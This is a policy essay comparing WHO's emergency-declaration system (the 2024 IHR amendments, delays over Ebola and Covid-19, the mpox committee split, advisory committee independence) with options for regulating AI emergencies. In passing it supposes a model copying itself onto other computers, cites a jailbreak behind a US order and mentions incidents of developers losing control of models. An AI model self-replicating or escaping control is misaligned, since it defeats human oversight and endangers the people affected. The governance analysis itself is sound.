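Under the regulations, a declaration by the Director-General doesn't release any money. WHO has a separate Contingency Fund for Emergencies, created by its member countries in 2015, that pays out on request. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise* gives the fund's target as up to $500,000 within 24 hours. That pays for a first team and some supplies. Donors may give more after a declaration, but they don't have to.

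Since the 2024 amendments, WHO must also work to remove barriers to "timely and equitable access" to health products during an emergency. It has to assess what countries need, publish the results and help countries expand production. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, welcomed the change but judged WHO's authority to act on it limited. For example, WHO can pass a manufacturer's technical file on a vaccine to a national regulator only if the manufacturer consents.

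### The 2024 amendments

Before 2024 the regulations had one level of alarm, and WHO's description of COVID-19 as a pandemic in March 2020 had no legal meaning under them. The amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC whose cause is a communicable disease and which meets four further conditions:

- the disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
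- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it calls for rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

All four criteria must be met, but the first three can be based on a forecast, so the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency before there is a pandemic. The procedure is the same as for a PHEIC, and the consequences are largely the same, since the main operative articles refer to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency" and treat the two alike. Within the regulations, the new level is mainly a stronger warning. It could matter more under the separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in 2025 and which uses the same definitions.

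Countries rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", a level below a PHEIC for events that needed WHO's recommendations but were not yet emergencies. The Director-General therefore still has no formal alert to issue for a worrying outbreak that does not meet the definition of a PHEIC.

Amendments bind every country that does not reject them in time. The 2024 amendments came into force on 19 September 2025 for most countries, and a year later for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier change to the timetable. Eleven countries rejected the amendments during 2025. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines had not finished their domestic approval procedures, so their rejections may be temporary. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons, mostly worries about sovereignty. WHO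 could therefore declare a pandemic emergency even though some of its largest members have not accepted that level of alarm.

The United States started the revision in January 2022 with its own package of proposals, but it rejected the result in July 2025. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the Trump administration gave notice. A country outside WHO can still join the regulations by giving notice that it accepts them. Unless the United States does so, it is doubtful whether they still bind it.

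### What could carry over to AI

The most useful feature to copy is probably that the bar for reporting an event is lower than the bar for declaring an emergency. An AI law could require a developer to report within 24 hours if, say, two of these were true: the possible harm is serious, the model did something that its evaluations had not predicted, or the problem could spread beyond the developer's control. As with the deaths in Ituri, the developer would not need to know the cause first. Developers would report many false alarms, but each would use some staff time without taking any system offline.

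The 48-hour limit on consultation would also help. US officials say they asked Anthropic to pause Fable 5 before they ordered anything. With a fixed period, both sides would have known how long they had to reach agreement and what would follow if they failed. But 48 hours would be far too long for a model that was already copying itself onto other computers, so the law would need an exception for harm in progress.

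Article 17 contains another rule worth borrowing. Before making a recommendation, the Director-General must consider measures no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. If Lutnick had faced such a test in June, he would have had to explain why restricting every foreign user was better than, for instance, restricting only the accounts that used the jailbreak. The affected country may also propose ending the emergency and argue for it before the committee. Anthropic had no comparable right and had to negotiate.

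The Director-General's freedom to decide is much harder to transfer to AI emergencies, because that freedom suits a role whose advice governments may ignore. A judge reviewing an emergency order would want to know what the official had to prove, and neither the word "extraordinary" nor the list in Article 12 specifies this.

The condition about international spread wouldn't work for AI either. Most frontier models have users in dozens of countries from the day of release, so nearly all of them would meet it. But a dangerous model in internal use might not cross a border until it was too late to stop it.

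WHO's existing powers would cover one kind of AI disaster, an outbreak that somebody started with a model's help, because the regulations apply to disease of any origin. The Director-General could issue advice about travellers, cargo and vaccines, but could not make the developer switch off the model.

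## Delay and political pressure in the WHO's declarations

WHO's Director-General has declared an emergency nine times since the regulations came into force in 2007. There were no declarations in 2025 and one in 2026.

| Emergency | First alert | Declared | Days | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | none | 5 May 2014 | – | still open |
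| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika | 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 62 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | 26 June 2020 |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, worldwide | 13 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 71 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, central Africa | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 | 5 September 2025 |
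| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | still open |

The first alert is the earliest formal warning that reached WHO or that health authorities published, and some of these starting points are debatable. Polio has no first alert because it was an old disease that had begun to spread faster. The Zika count starts with a warning about neurological disorders, which were the reason for the emergency, although Brazil had found the virus seven months earlier. The intervals still vary far too much for the choice of starting date to explain. WHO took less than two weeks to declare an emergency over swine flu and almost a year to declare one over Ebola in eastern Congo, which was far deadlier to those who caught it.

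### West Africa, 2014

WHO published its first notice of Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014, when the country had reported 49 cases. The Emergency Committee first met on 6 August, after the virus had reached Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency two days later. By then WHO had counted 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

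WHO's senior staff had discussed a declaration two months earlier, according to internal emails and memos that the Associated Press published in March 2015. Chan was warned in a June 2014 memo that declaring an emergency, or even convening the committee, "could be seen as a hostile act". Staff also worried about harming the affected countries' economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. Article 12 lets the Director-General weigh interference with international traffic, but it does not list offence to a government as a factor.

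Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, defended the delay by telling the Associated Press that a declaration tends to make governments restrict travel instead of sending people and money. He was partly right. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts commissioned by WHO, found in July 2015 that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures beyond what WHO advised. But the panel also called the delay unjustifiable. Despite the wait, the three worst-hit countries still faced restrictions, and by then the epidemic was much larger.

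It is less clear when Chan should have acted. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a study of the outbreak in Liberia, argues that the epidemic met the legal test in March, and traces WHO's hesitation partly to its overreaction to swine flu in 2009. March seems early to me. Every previous Ebola outbreak had ended after at most a few hundred cases, and 49 cases gave little reason to expect anything different. The failure to act in June is much harder to defend, because by then WHO's own staff thought the question serious enough to put to Chan.

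Four expert panels then reviewed the response. Many of their recommendations repeated conclusions from an outbreak some 20 years earlier in Kikwit, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*. Chan set up another committee to discuss the Interim Assessment Panel's report and, according to *Public health round-up* (2015), to check how far the recommendations from the swine flu review had been carried out. Experts had apparently diagnosed the problems well enough, but governments had much less reason to fix them once an outbreak was over.

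The 2014 memos suggest that an AI regulator would hesitate to declare an emergency if it depended on developers' goodwill. A company that voluntarily lets officials test its models can also stop. An official who expects to lose access after a declaration has a reason to wait, and can sincerely believe that waiting is prudent, because losing access would make the next danger harder to detect. A legal right to inspect models would help because the company couldn't withdraw it.

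### Eastern Congo, 2018–19

Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in its eastern provinces on 1 August 2018. The Emergency Committee advised against declaring an emergency three times, and its reasons changed:

- In October 2018 the committee said that WHO should not declare an emergency "at this time". It saw a high risk of spread within Congo and the region but thought spread beyond neighbouring countries unlikely.
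- In April 2019 it saw "no added benefit" in a declaration.
- In June 2019, after Ebola had reached Uganda, it accepted that the event was extraordinary and that the disease had spread internationally. It asked other countries for more money, but still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria.

In June, after more than 1,400 people had died, the committee judged the risk of wider spread to be low and the risk of damage to Congo's economy to be high. On 14 July doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a city of about a million people with an international airport. Three days later, after about 2,500 cases, the committee changed its advice and Tedros declared an emergency.

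None of the three criteria concerns whether a declaration would do any good. It was still reasonable for the committee to consider this, because WHO and its partners were already running a large response, with a vaccine, and a declaration might have added nothing except border closures. But the committee presented its judgment about whether a declaration would help as a judgment about the outbreak itself. A health minister in a neighbouring country who read that there was no emergency could easily conclude that the danger was small.

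The forecast that a declaration would bring no benefit also looks doubtful. The World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response a week after the declaration, although it had probably started work on the package earlier. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, which drew lessons from West Africa, had argued that a country's need for outside help should be a primary condition for declaring. By that standard, the committee's appeal for funds in June was a reason to declare.

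There was also pressure to declare an emergency. After the declaration, Congo's health minister said he hoped it was not the work of aid groups that wanted to raise money. Tedros had said that fundraising would be an inappropriate reason to declare.

AI officials will face the same temptation. A model may be dangerous while hospitals rely on it and the country's technology industry depends on its maker. This dependence is a good reason to choose a narrower order or give customers time to switch. But if it influences the finding of whether the model is a hazard, the public hears "no hazard" when the official means "a hazard, but a shutdown would be too disruptive". Foreign governments and other companies running similar models would then have no warning.

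### Covid-19, January 2020

On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Its 15-member committee met on 22 January, found the information from China insufficient and met again the next day. Members split almost evenly but decided it was too early to declare an emergency, and they asked the Chinese authorities for more data (Villarreal, 2022). That same day, China closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people.

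The committee met again on 30 January, and Tedros declared an emergency. In the week between the meetings, confirmed cases rose from about 580 to 7,818, though some of the rise was due to more testing. Jee (2020), a committee member, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the declaration was to alert countries with weak health systems so that they could prepare.

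There is good evidence that China withheld information and some evidence that it lobbied against a declaration. The Associated Press obtained recordings of WHO meetings from early January in which officials complained that China was giving them too little information, while WHO praised China in public. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it. The New York Times later reported that China's ambassador in Geneva had made clear that his government would see a declaration as a vote of no confidence. It is harder to show that this changed the committee's decision. About half the members were ready to declare an emergency regardless, and the others could point out that WHO then knew of no person-to-person spread outside China.

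President Trump suspended US funding for WHO in April 2020, accusing it of mismanaging the outbreak and covering up its spread, and gave notice of withdrawal in July. The accusation was partly self-serving. On 24 January, the day after the committee decided to wait, Trump thanked China for its "transparency". But the recordings support the narrower complaint that WHO passed on China's assurances without being able to check them.

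Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) raised a different objection, that WHO had not properly interpreted or applied the legal criteria. The definition requires only a risk to other countries, so limited data on a fast-growing outbreak can be a reason to declare. WHO used this reasoning for Ebola in May 2026.

If missing data counts as a reason to wait, whoever holds the data can delay the decision by handing it over slowly. An AI developer's lawyers would have plausible reasons to review everything first. The regulator could set a deadline and then decide with whatever data it has. It could also issue a provisional order when a gap in the data is unexplained. This would sometimes penalise a developer that was merely disorganised, so the order would have to be short-lived.

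### What the studies of delay found

In a 2018 study, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg examined the delays in responding to swine flu, Ebola in West Africa and Zika. They found that weak surveillance caused less of the delay than the slowness of then mobilising other countries. They also considered seven possible influences on speed, and the cases were consistent with the idea that the world responds faster to new diseases, outside holiday periods, and when Americans fall ill.

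The number of affected countries did not seem to drive WHO's declarations as expected. Swine flu had reached only three countries when WHO declared an emergency, while Zika had reached 21, according to YFile, the news site of York University in Canada. All three declarations came within days of the first infections of US citizens, and Hoffman suggested that such infections might even be necessary for a global response.

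Three cases are too few to support that conclusion, and the study offered its hypotheses as a starting point for further tests. An American infection can also be a sign that a disease is spreading widely, which would be a legitimate reason to declare an emergency. The 2026 outbreak is a counterexample, because Tedros declared the emergency on 17 May, three days before a laboratory confirmed the first American case (WHO, 2026).

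*How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Maffioli, 2020) offers the opinion that governments moved faster on Covid-19 than on Ebola in 2014 because China matters more to the world economy. If so, China's economic weight made the committee's decision more delicate but also made other governments pay attention sooner.

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, tested consistency instead of speed. They read all 66 official statements from committee meetings between 2009 and January 2020, covering nine outbreaks, and recorded which of the three legal criteria each statement relied on: an extraordinary event, a risk of international spread, and the need for a coordinated response. They found little consistency:

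- When the committee first recommended an emergency over Zika, its statement mentioned none of the three criteria explicitly.
- In 2016 another committee advised against an emergency over yellow fever, although its statements described a risk of international spread and a need for more international support.
- Committees treated poor knowledge of a virus as part of what made swine flu and Zika extraordinary. They never called MERS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, extraordinary, nor Covid-19 in its first two meetings.
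- A coming pilgrimage to Mecca counted as a reason to keep the polio emergency open, but the committee on MERS did not count it as a risk, even though most MERS cases were in Saudi Arabia.

The study covered only written statements, not press conferences, where officials sometimes explained more, so the committees may have reasoned better than their statements suggest. But anyone trying to hold WHO to its rules must rely mostly on the written reasons. In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein extended the analysis to 101 statements. They found the same inconsistency, but also more detail and a clearer structure since Covid-19, so WHO could explain itself better without waiting for a new treaty.

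The WHO can give inconsistent reasons for its decisions on whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) because nobody can challenge those decisions in court. An AI regulator would have to defend such inconsistencies to a judge.

### Was delay the main failure?

An earlier declaration probably would not have made much difference for Covid-19. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, concluded in May 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days earlier than it did. But the panel also found that only a minority of countries responded to the declaration with comprehensive measures. Most waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February a lost month. Many governments moved only after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration.

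The two failures may be connected, since the committee's public hesitation a week earlier may have made it easier for governments to hesitate too. By March many countries also had full hospitals, so it is hard to tell whether they acted because of the word "pandemic" or because of their own patients. Still, an earlier alarm would have achieved little if governments had ignored it for longer.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak comes closer to testing what a fast declaration can achieve on its own. Tedros declared an emergency within 12 days of the first alert, without waiting for a committee, which WHO (2026) described as a first. He also raised the outbreak's total funding from WHO's contingency fund to $3.9 million. Six months later, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 5,678 confirmed deaths in Congo. Of the 720 most recent deaths, 452 had occurred outside treatment centres.

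Much of the damage occurred before anyone could declare an emergency. The Red Cross believes that three of its workers caught the virus on 27 March, seven weeks before a laboratory identified it. The first samples tested negative because the test detected only the more common Ebola virus. Armed conflict then kept response teams away from many of the sick. In this outbreak, unlike the three that Hoffman and Silverberg studied, detecting the virus took far longer than declaring the emergency.

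Uganda had the same warning and stopped its outbreak, with no new cases after 16 July, according to WHO. It had only a few cases at the start and no comparable war in the affected area. Its government quickly postponed a religious festival that can attract two million people, and also closed the border with Congo, against WHO's advice. The warning may have helped, but what Uganda was able and willing to do in response surely mattered more.

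The false negatives should particularly concern AI regulators. Capability evaluations cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, and a model can pass them while doing something dangerous that nobody anticipated, so even a regulator with excellent powers to declare a hazard could learn of one weeks late.

If one developer's model turns out to have a dangerous ability, developers of similar models need to check theirs, and cloud companies and customers need to know what to do. An emergency order binds only the company it names. Unless the law or a prior plan says what everyone else must do, they may well wait and see, as most governments did in the lost month of February 2020.

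### Why a reporting country fears the alarm

Countries that report an outbreak can quickly face travel restrictions or border closures. South Africa reported the omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days the United States, Britain and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this amounted to punishing the country for its skill at detecting variants. In May 2026, WHO thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness", but Uganda still closed its border with Congo ten days later.

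The incentive is simple enough to write down. Let A be the aid that a government expects if it reports early, H the harm that early reporting prevents, s the share of that harm that would fall on its own people, and B the cost of the bans that follow. If the government considers only its own country, it reports when

A + sH > B.

The rest of the world bears the remaining harm, (1 − s)H, and would often want a report when the government does not. WHO can try to raise A or persuade others to lower B, but it controls neither. Governments also have reason to impose bans. Some islands that closed their borders early kept Covid-19 out for many months, so it is unrealistic to expect every country to leave its borders open because WHO asks.

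An AI developer has even less reason to report. It may receive no aid, so A is close to zero, and the victims of a cyberattack that used its model would mostly be strangers, so s is small. B is what the developer would lose under an emergency order. Bans are an unwanted side effect of raising the alarm about a disease, but restricting an AI model is the whole purpose of declaring it an emergency, so a regulator can't promise that reporting will have no consequences.

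The regulator can, however, punish silence, which WHO cannot. If F is the penalty for concealment and q is the chance that outsiders discover it, the developer's side of the inequality gains qF. If an order would cost the developer $100 million, the developer would bear none of the harm, and the chance of discovery is one in five, the penalty has to exceed $500 million for reporting to be worthwhile. Protecting employees who report dangers would raise q, so a smaller penalty would do. The regulator could also lower B by issuing narrower orders to developers that come forward promptly, though it would have to keep the power to shut down a model that is too dangerous for anything less.

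### The case for graded alerts

With a yes-or-no alarm, the WHO has to use the same declaration to raise money, warn neighbouring countries, and tell the whole world to prepare. Tedros has argued for intermediate levels since the disputes over Ebola and Covid-19. With a middle level, the committee could have asked for funds and vigilance in April 2019 without issuing its strongest warning. In January 2020, members who wanted more data could have agreed on a lower alert while they waited.

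Sceptics can reply that every new level adds another threshold to argue over, and that frightened governments might impose travel bans at amber as readily as at red. People could also learn to ignore frequent mid-level alerts. WHO also has other ways to express degrees of danger. In May 2026 it rated the risk from Ebola as very high in Congo, high in the region and low worldwide. Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency, can declare a continental emergency and did so for this outbreak. allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency* (2026) reported that in September the agency's experts advised keeping that status despite their "cautious optimism".

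The case for a middle alert level seems stronger than the case against it, though nobody has tried one under the regulations. In 2024 WHO's members rejected a lower alert and instead added the pandemic emergency as the highest level. A higher level may help when governments ignore an existing alert, as they did in February 2020, but it would not have helped in 2014 or 2019, when WHO was reluctant to issue any alert.

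Graded alerts should suit AI better than disease, because each level could carry its own legal duties. The lowest level might require a developer to preserve its logs and give government testers access. The next might require it to stop accepting new users, before a shutdown was considered. In June 2026 the US government had no such steps between its request to Anthropic and its order.

Customers might still abandon a model at the first amber warning, which would give its developer nearly as much reason to hide problems as a shutdown would. The regulator could keep the lowest level confidential, as WHO does with most notifications at first, but then people using the model would not know that officials were worried about it.

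## What expert committees should decide

Any law that sets alert levels needs somebody to judge whether a model has reached one. Ministers can rarely do this themselves, so they turn to experts. How much power the experts should have is a separate question.

### Four roles for experts

A law can give experts any of four roles:

- They can raise an alert on their own initiative, which the regulator must then consider.
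- They can advise an official, who makes the decision.
- They can hold a veto, so that the official may act only if they agree.
- They can make the decision themselves, as the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee does with interest rates.

A right to raise an alert has few drawbacks. It gives the regulator a source of information other than the developer, and an official who has received a written warning can't later claim ignorance. But the official can still do nothing, and a leaked alert can hurt a company even when the danger turns out not to exist.

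The usual argument for limiting experts to advice is that whoever makes the decision should be answerable for it. *Why ethical frameworks fail to deliver in a pandemic* argues that the final decision must rest with a responsible public health official, and that the advisers' names and advice should be public. This seems right for AI too. Someone who understands a model's hacking abilities may know little about what happens to a hospital that suddenly loses its software, and voters can't remove an adviser who gets it wrong. But an official can choose agreeable advisers, or blame them for a decision that was really political.

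A committee veto protects a company against an official with a grudge. In June 2026 Lutnick would have had to persuade a committee that the jailbreak was dangerous before he could restrict Fable 5. But a veto would also block some orders in real emergencies. Suppose an official would order a shutdown in 90 percent of real emergencies and 20 percent of false alarms, and a committee would approve a shutdown in 80 percent of real emergencies and 10 percent of false alarms. If the two judge independently, requiring both to agree cuts wrongful orders from 20 percent of false alarms to 2 percent, but it also cuts the share of real emergencies that lead to an order from 90 percent to 72 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice both effects would be smaller, because the official and the committee would look at much the same evidence and make many of the same mistakes.

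English mental health law normally requires two doctors to recommend detaining a patient. In an emergency one is enough, but the detention lapses after 72 hours unless a second doctor agrees. An AI law could similarly let an official issue a provisional order alone and require the committee's agreement to keep it in force.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 gives some reason to let experts decide. WHO's staff worried about offending governments, and a committee with its own authority would have had less reason to worry. However, issuing an emergency order also requires weighing the danger against the disruption the order would cause, and expertise in AI doesn't settle how much disruption a country should accept. Companies and governments would also start lobbying the committee instead of the minister.

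### How WHO's committee works

WHO's Director-General selects the members of each Emergency Committee from a roster of experts or from WHO's other advisory panels, according to WHO's *IHR Emergency Committee*. At least one member should be nominated by the affected country. Villarreal called the members "handpicked" and noted that Directors-General had so far always followed their views.

The committee was less powerful than that record suggests, because the Director-General also decides when it meets. In 2014 the members could hardly have advised an earlier declaration, because Chan didn't convene them until August. If an expert body can speak only when an official asks, an official who doesn't want its advice can simply not ask. That is a good reason to combine advice with a right to raise alerts.

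WHO now publishes the names and affiliations of its emergency committee members along with reports of their meetings, as WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* shows. It keeps the discussions confidential. Africa CDC has disclosed less about the expert group that recommended it declare an mpox emergency in 2024. Fifteen of the group's 20 members took part, but *From PHEIC to PHECs* reports finding no public explanation of how the agency had selected them or whether they decided by vote or consensus.

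In 2019 Mark Eccleston-Turner and Adam Kamradt-Scott criticised the committee for weighing matters outside the legal criteria during the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo. The obvious example was the committee's argument that a declaration would bring "no added benefit". The legal scholar David Fidler was harsher. He accused the committee of having "inserted language that the IHR does not contain" and called this an abuse of its role, in a passage that Pielke quotes in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*.

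Even if the committee was right to consider a declaration's effects, disease specialists have no special skill at forecasting border closures and donations, which is work for economists and diplomats. It would be better to ask the members two questions, whether the event meets the criteria and whether a declaration would help, and to publish both answers. The official could then overrule them on the second question without appearing to dispute the science.

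### Swine flu, 2009

The first Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 25 April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. It advised WHO for more than a year, including on whether to raise the pandemic alert to phase 6, the highest level. Chan did so on 11 June, which declared a pandemic and brought into effect contracts that some governments had signed with vaccine makers.

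WHO kept almost all the members' names secret, saying that this protected them from outside pressure. The virus turned out to be mild for most people, and governments were left with large stocks of vaccine they didn't need. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ reported that experts who had helped to write WHO's earlier guidance on flu drugs had also taken money from the drugs' manufacturers. Politicians at the Council of Europe, a human rights body, accused WHO of lacking transparency. Some critics alleged that drug companies had engineered the alarm.

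WHO released the committee members' names when the emergency ended in August 2010. Several members had declared links to vaccine makers, such as consulting fees or research funding. A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping the members' identities secret and said WHO lacked adequate procedures for disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

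The finding is believable, since a new flu virus was spreading between continents, which would have worried any sensible panel. But it came two years late, from a review WHO itself had convened. If WHO had published the names and interests in April 2009, critics could have checked the claims at the time and WHO could have replaced anyone whose ties were too close. Secrecy may well protect members from lobbying for a few days, but this committee served for more than a year.

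The legal scholar Heath, who studied WHO's handling of swine flu and Ebola, proposes "epistemic openness" and "forced dissent" as principles for emergency decisions. This means an institution should let outsiders examine what it knows and should deliberately draw out disagreement.

### Mpox, 2022

Disagreement among committee members became public during the outbreak of mpox, then known as monkeypox. The Emergency Committee first met on 23 June 2022, when countries had reported 3,040 cases. Tedros later revealed that 11 members had thought the outbreak was not an emergency and three had thought it was. The committee nevertheless presented its advice against a declaration as a consensus, and WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that he agreed with that advice.

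He called the committee back on 21 July. By the time he announced his decision two days later, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, and five deaths. WHO (2022) reported that 15 of the 16 members took part. An ethics officer asked each of them about conflicts of interest and found none. The staff told them that WHO still rated the risk as high in Europe and moderate everywhere else, as it had in June.

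Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Supporters could point to Spain, where each infected man was passing the virus to an estimated 1.8 others within networks of men who have sex with men, so the outbreak was still growing there. Opponents could point out that the estimates outside those networks were below one, too low to sustain an outbreak. They could also argue that most cases were mild and that an alarm might stigmatise gay men.

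Tedros declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's recommendation. He said he had "to act as a tie breaker," although the count was nine to six (Health Policy Watch, *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak*, 2022). Kupferschmidt's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* reports WHO's explanation that a committee without a consensus had given no advice, so he had not rejected any. Tedros also objected to calling the count a vote, telling reporters at a press conference, "The committee doesn't decide" (WHO, 2022).

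He was right about the law, and he gave his reasons the same day, as an official who departs from expert opinion should. His claim that there was no advice is much weaker. Three dissenters did not prevent a consensus in June, but six did in July, and no published rule sets how many are enough. An official who can treat a divided committee as having given no advice can decide as they like when the evidence is hardest to interpret. It would have been more honest to say that most members disagreed with him and explain why he thought they were wrong.

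The committee met again in October and decided by consensus that the outbreak still met the criteria, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). That gives Tedros some support, though extending an emergency is an easier decision than declaring one. Stephen Morse, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, had warned in July that declaring emergencies too often could desensitise people.

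An AI committee should hold a recorded vote and publish the minority's reasons. Members might speak less frankly if companies could identify them, so the regulator could publish the vote count and the arguments without attributing them to individual members.

### When a minister replaces the committee

Members of the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices had less protection than WHO's committee members, who could disagree with Tedros and keep their places. The US committee has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on vaccines since 1964. Insurers must pay for the vaccines it recommends once the CDC's director adopts its recommendations.

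On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He said that the committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*. He announced the first replacements two days later, although choosing members had usually taken about two years. Among other changes, the new committee stopped advising that nearly all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the new committee.

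The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. The federal judge found that only six of the 15 members then serving appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). US law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and for their task. The judge held that the new committee probably failed this test, and suspended 13 appointments, three of the committee's votes and the January cut.

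The government replied that its appointees had wide clinical and research experience, and that a court should suspend no more appointments than needed to restore balance (*Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal*, 2026). At an appeals court hearing on 6 October, the chief judge said that Murphy's order did not explain why blocking the appointees was justified (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). The government did not appeal against the rulings on the votes or the January cut.

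The courts therefore gave the committee some protection, but it was slow and incomplete. Murphy ruled nine months after the dismissals and did not return the 17 experts to their seats. By the October hearing, the committee had not met since the ruling because it had too few members for a quorum. An AI committee with a veto would be especially vulnerable, because a minister who opposed all restrictions on AI could block every emergency order by dismissing its members and appointing nobody. The law would need fixed terms for members, a short list of grounds for dismissal, and a rule that lets the official act alone when the committee has no quorum.

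### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU has already given AI experts a formal right to raise an alert. Its main AI law, the AI Act, created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work in universities, and they include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

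The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects, for instance, that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The procedure is in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Members may start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the Commission.
2. A majority of all the members must approve it, which means 31 of the 60.
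3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, seek restrictions or close the alert. If it asks for more details, the two weeks don't start until it has them.

This is too slow for an emergency. If the panel had sent an alert on 12 June 2026, the day of Lutnick's order, the AI Office could have taken until 26 June to answer, by which time Mythos 5 was already partly back. The office may move faster but doesn't have to. It must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a developer, but the regulation doesn't require reasons when it closes an alert. Requiring them would make it harder for the office to dismiss an alert quietly.

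The panel's members have better protection than the vaccine advisers did. The regulation lets the Commission end the membership of an expert who resigns or breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, and it does not list unwelcome advice as a reason for dismissal. But terms last only two years, and the Commission decides whom to reappoint.

### Government institutes and private verifiers

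Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States employ their own testers, who can examine a model for weeks, which a panel of professors serving part-time can't do. The testers' government salaries also remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The institutes' findings are only advice, since neither can order a model off the market, and both depend heavily on developers' cooperation for access.

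Both institutes sit inside government departments, so their independence from ministers is doubtful. The June order also showed that a minister may not have to consult them. A law could require the minister to ask for the institute's assessment and publish it, with secrets removed, within a few days of an order. Staff could still feel pressure because the government controls their budget, but a minister would find it harder to ignore their assessment without the public knowing.

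Private verifiers, companies that check developers' safety work, could add more testers than governments can afford to hire. The FRONTIER Act would require them to refer serious dangers to the government. Referral is probably the right role for them, because a company that sells its services to developers shouldn't also decide whether to shut one down. If developers can choose their own verifiers, though, a firm known for frequent referrals may soon lose its clients.

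### Who can judge without a stake?

Most people who can judge a frontier model work for a developer or receive money from one, so it is hard to avoid relying on them. For example, the evidence for the June order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, and most of the evidence against the order came from Anthropic.

Adding a rival's engineers to balance the developer's would not make the committee neutral. A rival may want the developer's system suspended, but if its own model has the same weakness, it also has reason to argue that the weakness is minor.

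The EU bars its panel members, during their term, from working for a provider of AI models or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Former employees may serve, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. This is a sensible compromise, because people who have worked inside a laboratory know where problems are likely to be found. It is harder to decide about an expert whose employer tests models under contract to developers. The rule refers to the expert's own contracts, so the Commission has to judge from the declarations how much the employer's income from developers affects the expert's independence.

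The Commission pays panel members for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. They are therefore unpaid for the work most likely to annoy both developers and the Commission. A small fixed budget for these alerts, controlled by the panel, would fix this.

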